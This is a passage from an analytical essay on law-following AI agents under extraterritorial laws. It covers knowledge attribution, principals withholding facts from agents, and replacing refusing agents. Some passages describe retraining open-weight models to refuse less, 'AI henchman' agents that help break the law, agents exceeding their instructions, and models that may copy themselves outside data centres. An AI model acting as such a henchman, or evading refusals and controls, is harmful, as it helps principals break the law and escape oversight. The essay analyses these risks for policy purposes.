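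Courts have sometimes looked to the law of the place where a contract must be performed. In 1920 the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise to pay freight in Barcelona above the maximum that Spanish law allowed there. This approach works for a payment at a port, but a dollar transfer happens in several places. A company can also choose where it performs a contract, so the approach rewards the relocation that extraterritorial laws are meant to defeat.

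American judges weigh the two countries' interests by considering each party's nationality, where the conduct took place, whom it was meant to harm and how each country could enforce its law. A principal can change several of these facts by relocating. An agent is badly placed to judge them impartially because it works for one side.

Referring the decision to a human is the most sensible choice if the agent explains both laws and holds the payment until the human decides. The human could ask the American authorities for a licence or the Chinese commerce ministry for an exemption. But if the human is only the manager who gave the order, the principal decides for itself. An independent lawyer would be a better choice, but the company would be paying the lawyer as well as the manager.

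Sometimes the agent can suggest a way to avoid the conflict. If Hengli's supplier accepted Chinese currency, the payment would not have to go through New York. The United States might still threaten the bank with secondary sanctions, which cut foreigners off from American finance for dealing with a sanctioned company. That threat does not by itself impose a legal duty on a foreigner with no American connection, so a law-following agent could treat it as a business risk.

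A developer could also adapt the argument that the Supreme Court left open in 1958 by having the agent ignore a blocking statute if its principal had moved in order to come under it. Motives are hard to prove, since a company can usually find another reason for moving. The rule would also not apply to a rival that had always been in B, and B could still punish the company because its agent ignored the statute.

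### Honouring every state's claims

Hong Kong makes a claim as broad as Thailand's. Article 38 of its national security law covers offences committed against Hong Kong from anywhere in the world by people who are not permanent residents. Those offences include advocating Hong Kong's separation from China and asking foreign governments to impose sanctions on Hong Kong, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Since 2023 the Hong Kong police have offered rewards of up to HK$1 million for help in catching activists who live abroad. Suppose a Canadian in Toronto asks an AI agent to draft a letter urging her government to impose such sanctions. An agent that honours every state's claim to regulate conduct abroad would have to refuse, just as it would refuse to sell controlled chips in Norway because of American law. A developer whose agent honours only the American claim needs a reason other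 than the claim being American.

Kolt and colleagues' human rights filter would probably exclude Article 38 as well as the Thai law. But it doesn't help in choosing between China's licence requirement for magnets and the American one for chips, because neither restricts speech.

A developer could instead require reciprocity, so that the agent honours a claim only if the principal's own state makes the same kind of claim. An American company could then hardly object to the Chinese magnet rule. But reciprocity would not reliably exclude Article 38, because the United States also punishes some foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security. The developer would still have to decide how similar two claims must be.

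A developer could also use the test from extradition and have the agent follow a foreign law only if the principal's own country forbids the same conduct. The Canadian could get her letter, and the agent would still refuse to help with bribery and most price-fixing. It would often not enforce export controls or parts of the GDPR, however. The test also fails to prevent escape by relocation if "own country" means the principal's present home, because the betting company could move to a country with no betting ban. If it means the country the principal came from, the agent has to decide how long that country's law should apply to a company after it moves.

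Developers could instead approve a list of countries whose extraterritorial laws count, such as democracies with independent courts. This would be easy to apply, but a country's form of government is a poor guide to whether a particular law should count. Chinese developers would presumably write a different list, so a principal could escape a country's law by choosing an agent whose list left that country out.

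## Hidden facts and replacement of the AI

An agent may apply the right country's law, whether or not punishment is likely, and still do something that law forbids because it lacks an important fact. Premise 3 is that the AI knows the facts that make the law apply, and premise 5 is that the principal cannot simply replace the AI. A company that moves abroad has some control over whether these premises hold, since it decides what its agent sees and which agent it uses.

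### Facts and states of mind

Each of the four laws depends on facts that an agent with a small task may not have. The laws also differ in how much the offender must know.

| Law | What the offender must know or intend | What the agent may not see |
|---|---|---|
| American antitrust law | Rivals must agree, but the effect on the US need only be foreseeable to a sensible business person | That rivals agreed on the price it was given |
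| The GDPR | The company must intend to serve people in the Union, judged by outward signs, or monitor their behaviour | Where the people in a file are, and where else the company advertises |
| The FCPA | The payer must know, or be aware that it is highly probable, that money will reach an official | What a consultant does with his fee |
| US export controls | Often the buyer or the final use, though BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent | Which machines made the product, and who the customer's own customers are |

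An AI should apply the foreseeability test well, because the test depends on general knowledge of trade. An agent that negotiates display panels with a phone maker's Singapore subsidiary can work out that some of the phones will reach American shops. Lawfare's proceedings also describe research in which language models judged reasonableness much as people do, with both giving more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. The research concerned negligence, so it is only indirect evidence that a model would judge a cartel's effects as a jury would.

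The agreement between rivals is harder to detect. AU Optronics passed the written reports of the Crystal Meetings to its American staff. An agent that read them would have known about the cartel, but one that received only a target price would have seen what looked like ordinary bargaining.

An agent that profiles people from a file of Spanish-language posts may be unable to tell whether they are in Madrid or Mexico City, and so whether the GDPR applies. The company has less of an excuse. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), about a German landlord accused of keeping tenants' data for too long, the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, but don't have to show that its managers knew of the breach or identify the person responsible.

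### What it means for an AI to know something

One objection to law-following AI is that a machine has no mind, so it cannot break a law that requires knowledge or intent. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts cannot see into human minds either, and infer knowledge from outward evidence. They suggest that an AI could count as knowing any information that someone gave it while it was working, and perhaps also what it learned in later training or what appeared often in its original training data. They compare this to the rule that a company has notice of what is in its own records.

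The agent's written reasoning could also be evidence, although researchers doubt that it always reflects how a model reached its answer.

A session at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI, summarised in Lawfare's proceedings, contrasted two views of mental states. Realists look for the state the subject actually has, while interpretivists attribute whichever state best explains its behaviour. Participants were evenly split between these views for humans, but most preferred some form of interpretivism for AI. If an agent's paperwork for a shipment of servers gives Malaysia as the destination, but the agent calculates delivery times to Shenzhen, an interpretivist would conclude that the agent knows the servers are going to Shenzhen.

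O'Keefe and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require deciding whether an AI has a mind. An AI would commit the offence if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. This test is demanding for a system that can read ten years of invoices in minutes. If Halden, the invented pump maker, gave its agent every distributor contract, the agent should notice that one distributor gets a 25 per cent discount and the others get 10. If the agent received only that one contract, a reasonable person in its place would have no other discounts to compare it with.

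None of these tests helps with information the agent never received. A law-following agent refrains only from what it believes is illegal, so it would draft the contract.

### Deliberate ignorance

Courts do not let people escape liability by avoiding the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French company's deep fryer. It then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any American patents but did not mention the copying, and the lawyer found no infringement. The US Supreme Court held that the company had been wilfully blind to the French company's patent. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge when a person believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

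The lawyer had done nothing wrong, and a law-following AI in the lawyer's place might well have given the same answer. It would have done better only by asking where the design came from.

The same principle applies to foreign bribery. Frederic Bourke, an American handbag entrepreneur, invested in a promoter's plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company while the promoter was bribing officials. Jurors heard a recording in which Bourke and another investor speculated about bribes. They convicted him in 2009 of conspiring to violate the FCPA, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. In export control, BIS has long warned companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that normally reaches them.

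Criminal law also has the innocent agent principle, under which a person who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty of it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies it to people whom an AI agent hires online for physical tasks. He argues that their own liability probably depends on what they know. An AI that unknowingly does part of a crime is in a similar position to these workers.

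These rules blame whoever kept the others uninformed, which is enough when a court can reach that person. Suppose the betting company in country B does not tell its agent which customers are in A. A judge in A would probably find that the managers knew, but A could not collect the fine, and the agent would already have taken the bets. To support premise 3, the agent itself would have to treat the missing fact as a warning before it acts.

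A developer could build the agent to stop and ask whenever legality depends on a fact it lacks. The American rule on renting out computing power works similarly through its presumption about customers who withhold information. But companies often have good reasons to limit what software can see. The GDPR requires them to use only the personal data a task needs, so an agent that demanded every customer's full record could cause them to violate it. The agent should ask only for the fact that decides legality, which for the betting company is the customer's country.

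The managers could also lie to the AI. People deceive human suppliers too, as TSMC apparently found when its chips ended up with Huawei. An AI agent can check an answer against other evidence, but premise 3 fails if the answer is plausible and there is nothing to check it against.

### Pooled knowledge

Sometimes several people in a company each know some of the facts, but no one knows enough to be guilty. The best-known American case of this kind is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than that in a single visit, using several cheques that were each below the limit. The bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury convicted the bank, but McDonough and two former head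 tellers were acquitted.

The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction and considered it necessary for a large, compartmentalised company.

The ruling is narrower than this suggests. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) point out in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the bank also had to have broken the law wilfully. To find wilfulness, the court relied on one head teller who knew that the withdrawals were reportable and chose not to report one because McDonough was a good customer. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a company's flagrant indifference to its legal duties can also show wilfulness.

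Courts have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty intention. In an example from Nyquist and colleagues, one employee certifies to the government that a contractor has no conflict of interest, while another knows of the conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but it may not be guilty of a crime that requires someone to lie knowingly. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* reports that most federal appeals courts accept pooled knowledge but that courts rarely apply it.

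Requiring instead that one employee knew everything gives companies a reason to keep their staff uninformed. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* observes that pooling employees' knowledge reverses this incentive, since their ignorance no longer protects the company. Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey, takes a middle position. According to AlphaGalileo, he would pool employees' knowledge to deal with companies that interfere with the normal flow of information. American courts are moving in a similar direction, because they are reluctant to protect a company that divided up knowledge on purpose.

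English law traditionally treated the knowledge of a company's "directing mind and will", usually a senior manager, as the company's own. A sales clerk's knowledge would not normally have counted, and information held in the clerk's software would have been even less likely to count. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows when AI systems store and retrieve its information.

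Automation widens the gap. In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. If a company gives a whole task to AI agents, there may be no such individual. Petrin (2026) argues that liability rules requiring heightened knowledge or intent are vulnerable as AI systems act more opaquely and independently.

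Rules based on negligence work better here. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a deployer cannot excuse itself by calling an agent unpredictable, because published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. A deployer therefore knows, or ought to know, that this kind of harm can happen. That reasoning suits the GDPR, where negligence is enough for a fine, better than it suits the FCPA.

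### Whether one instance's knowledge counts for another

A company can run hundreds of copies of one model at the same time. The copies share their training but not the documents each receives. No court appears to have decided whether information given to one copy counts as known to another.

Suppose a hard-drive maker in Seagate's position uses one AI instance to buy factory equipment and another to negotiate with Huawei. The purchasing instance knows that the factory tests its drives on machines made with American technology, and the sales instance knows that the buyer is Huawei. Neither can tell that the sale needs an American licence, because the Huawei rule depends on both facts.

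Under the Bank of New England instruction, the company knows both. American agency law leads to much the same result. It generally treats a principal as knowing what its agents know about matters within their duties, except for facts that an agent must keep secret for someone else. The exception matters for AI because the same model may also work for the drive maker's competitors. What an instance learns while doing confidential work for a competitor should not count as known to the drive maker.

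But agency law attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal, not to the principal's other agents. The sales instance would remain innocent, as a human salesman would if the purchasing department had never spoken to him. Krook describes a version of this as the "many hands" problem, where several agents produce a bad result and nobody is clearly responsible for it.

Attributing knowledge to the company after the sale doesn't prevent the sale. For premise 3 to hold, the information must reach the sales instance before it agrees to sell. The company could have every instance check a shared record of the facts the main laws depend on, such as whether each product meets the production condition, or it could have one supervising instance review whole transactions. But both methods depend on the company, and a company that moved abroad to escape export controls would have little reason to keep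 the record accurate. A developer that ran the agents on its own servers could require such a check, but it would then have to inspect work across its customers, and many of them would resist that.

### An agent and an employee compared

An agent with access to all of a company's records can know more than any employee. It can compare discounts across distributors, look up who owns a customer and check the rules of several countries much faster than an export clerk could.

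An employee learns things that never reach the records. She attends meetings, hears why a colleague resigned and remembers last year's argument about a consultant. In the Alstom case, managers agreed to divide the consultants' fees at a meeting in Jakarta, and an agent with only the company's emails might have missed what people said there. The company can also choose exactly which files an agent opens, while it has less control over what an employee notices. The agent may start each job with no memory of the last one.

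However, an agent does worse work if the company withholds past orders, prices and correspondence from it, which is why companies want to connect their agents to as much as possible. A company that hides information to get one forbidden transaction done may therefore have a less useful agent for many lawful ones. This gives premise 3 some support that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. The support is strongest where the forbidden conduct is part of the daily business, as at the betting company, and weakest for a single bribe.

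### Replacement by people

A manager whose agent refuses can do the work himself or give it to his staff. How much work this takes depends on the law he wants to break. A bribe may need only a meeting and a bank transfer, and cartels fixed prices for a century without AI, so a refusal from the agent would only inconvenience these principals. But profiling 10,000 people in Spain by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. Clearview could not sort billions of faces by hand. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for mass data processing, where the harm is often spread thinly over many people, and weakest for bribery and price-fixing.

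Human staff also pose risks to a lawbreaking company that an AI henchman does not. O'Keefe and colleagues value human staff in government because some of them will refuse to take part in a dictator's plans. A company's staff can also refuse, or report a bribe to prosecutors in exchange for leniency. Lawfare's proceedings list reasons for people to obey the law that an AI would lack by default, including fear of prison, damage to their reputation and personal morality. An American sales director also remains subject to the FCPA when she moves to Singapore. If the company returns to human staff because its law-following agents refuse to break the law, these safeguards return too, though they are weaker and less predictable than the agents' reliable refusal.

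### Replacement by an unconstrained model

It is easier to replace the AI with another AI. Anyone who has the published weights of an open-weight model can retrain it, including to make it less willing to refuse. The developer cannot recall those weights, and even the American control on model weights, since repealed, did not cover published ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. In late 2024 it had estimated a gap of about a year, though by a different method. Such estimates rely mainly on test scores, and a model that does well on tests may be less reliable at long tasks. A company using an open-weight model would also have to run it itself or find a provider that would.

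Still, four months is a short wait for a company that has just moved its headquarters. Even a longer gap would matter little for most breaches of the four laws, because tasks like drafting a payment schedule or filling in a shipping form do not require the best model available. A restriction on the leading developers would mainly deter principals whose plans depend on the most capable agents, and most of the principals described so far do not need them.

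### Certified agents and certified chips

If a company can always find an AI henchman, the remaining option is to make henchmen less useful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could use agents that refuse to deal with any agent that isn't verifiably law-following. An agent might carry an ID showing that it had reached a minimum score on tests of legal compliance. They also suggest letting people cancel bad contracts that an AI henchman talked them into.

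Blycha and colleagues propose a broader system in which a registry would tie each AI system to an identified person or company responsible for it. Digital legal documents attached to the agent would set its limits, and software would check these and the applicable law each time the agent acts. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

The betting company, for example, can run any agent it likes in B, but it needs banks to move its customers' money and may need advertisers in A. If the banks' and advertisers' agents refused to deal with uncertified agents, the company would have to either use a certified agent, which would refuse to take the bets, or send a person to negotiate, which would bring back the disadvantages of using people.

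A certificate shows how an agent behaved in tests but not what its principal has told it, so a certified agent can still unknowingly do part of a forbidden transaction. The certifier also has to decide which countries' laws to test. If B certified agents only for obeying B's law, an agent that took bets from customers in A would pass. A's banks would then have to reject B's certificates, which would also shut out honest companies from B. Small firms that could not afford certification would be shut out too.

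O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest building the restriction into hardware. The specialised chips that run advanced AI are easier to control than software because they are easy to detect and count, and few companies make them. Chip makers could design them not to run agents without a certificate, much as Apple's hardware helps it control which apps people can install on an iPhone. Congress could then require the US government to run its agents only on such chips.

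Applying this to private companies would give the certifier a great deal of power. It would also take years to have much effect, because data centres would keep using the ordinary chips they already own. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, and Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If every American-designed chip had such a lock, buyers who did not want one would have another reason to choose Chinese chips.

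### Whether a mandate would have to reach abroad

A legislature that required agents to follow the law would have to decide whom to bind. O'Keefe and colleagues list four possibilities: the people who develop agents, possess them, deploy them (make them available to others) or use them. The table applies these to the betting company, which now runs its agent in B, and the last row adds a rule based on effects.

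| Whom A's mandate binds | Does it cover the company's agent in B? | Whom could A penalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in A | Only if the agent comes from A | The developer |
| Anyone who possesses, deploys or uses an agent in A | Probably not, because the company runs it in B | Nobody |
| Anyone whose agent acts on people in A | Yes, wherever the agent comes from | The company, if it has assets in A |

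A mandate limited to A's territory would let the company use an unconstrained foreign agent. The rule in the last row would cover the company, but it is also an extraterritorial law, like the EU AI Act's rule on output used in the Union. A would be no more likely to collect a fine for the company's choice of AI than one for its bets. If the penalty applied only to people who knowingly used an unconstrained agent, A would also have to prove what the managers knew.

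One advantage of the mandate over the betting ban is that a few large developers and chip makers supply a great many principals, and most of these companies have offices, customers and money in the big markets. A could fine a Californian developer that sold there, even though it could not reach the betting company. O'Keefe and colleagues also think it makes more sense to impose pre-release requirements on developers than on ordinary users, because there are fewer developers and they can more easily bear the cost. A would not need to pursue each user abroad when developers run the agents on their own servers.

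Open-weight models are the exception, because no supplier controls access to them after publication. A would have to regulate their publication, but a developer in a country without a mandate could still publish its weights for everyone. Closing that gap would take an agreement among the countries where developers work. The OECD's anti-bribery convention is a discouraging precedent, since China and India have not joined it. A single capable model published in a country outside the agreement would be enough for a company that needs only an ordinary agent.
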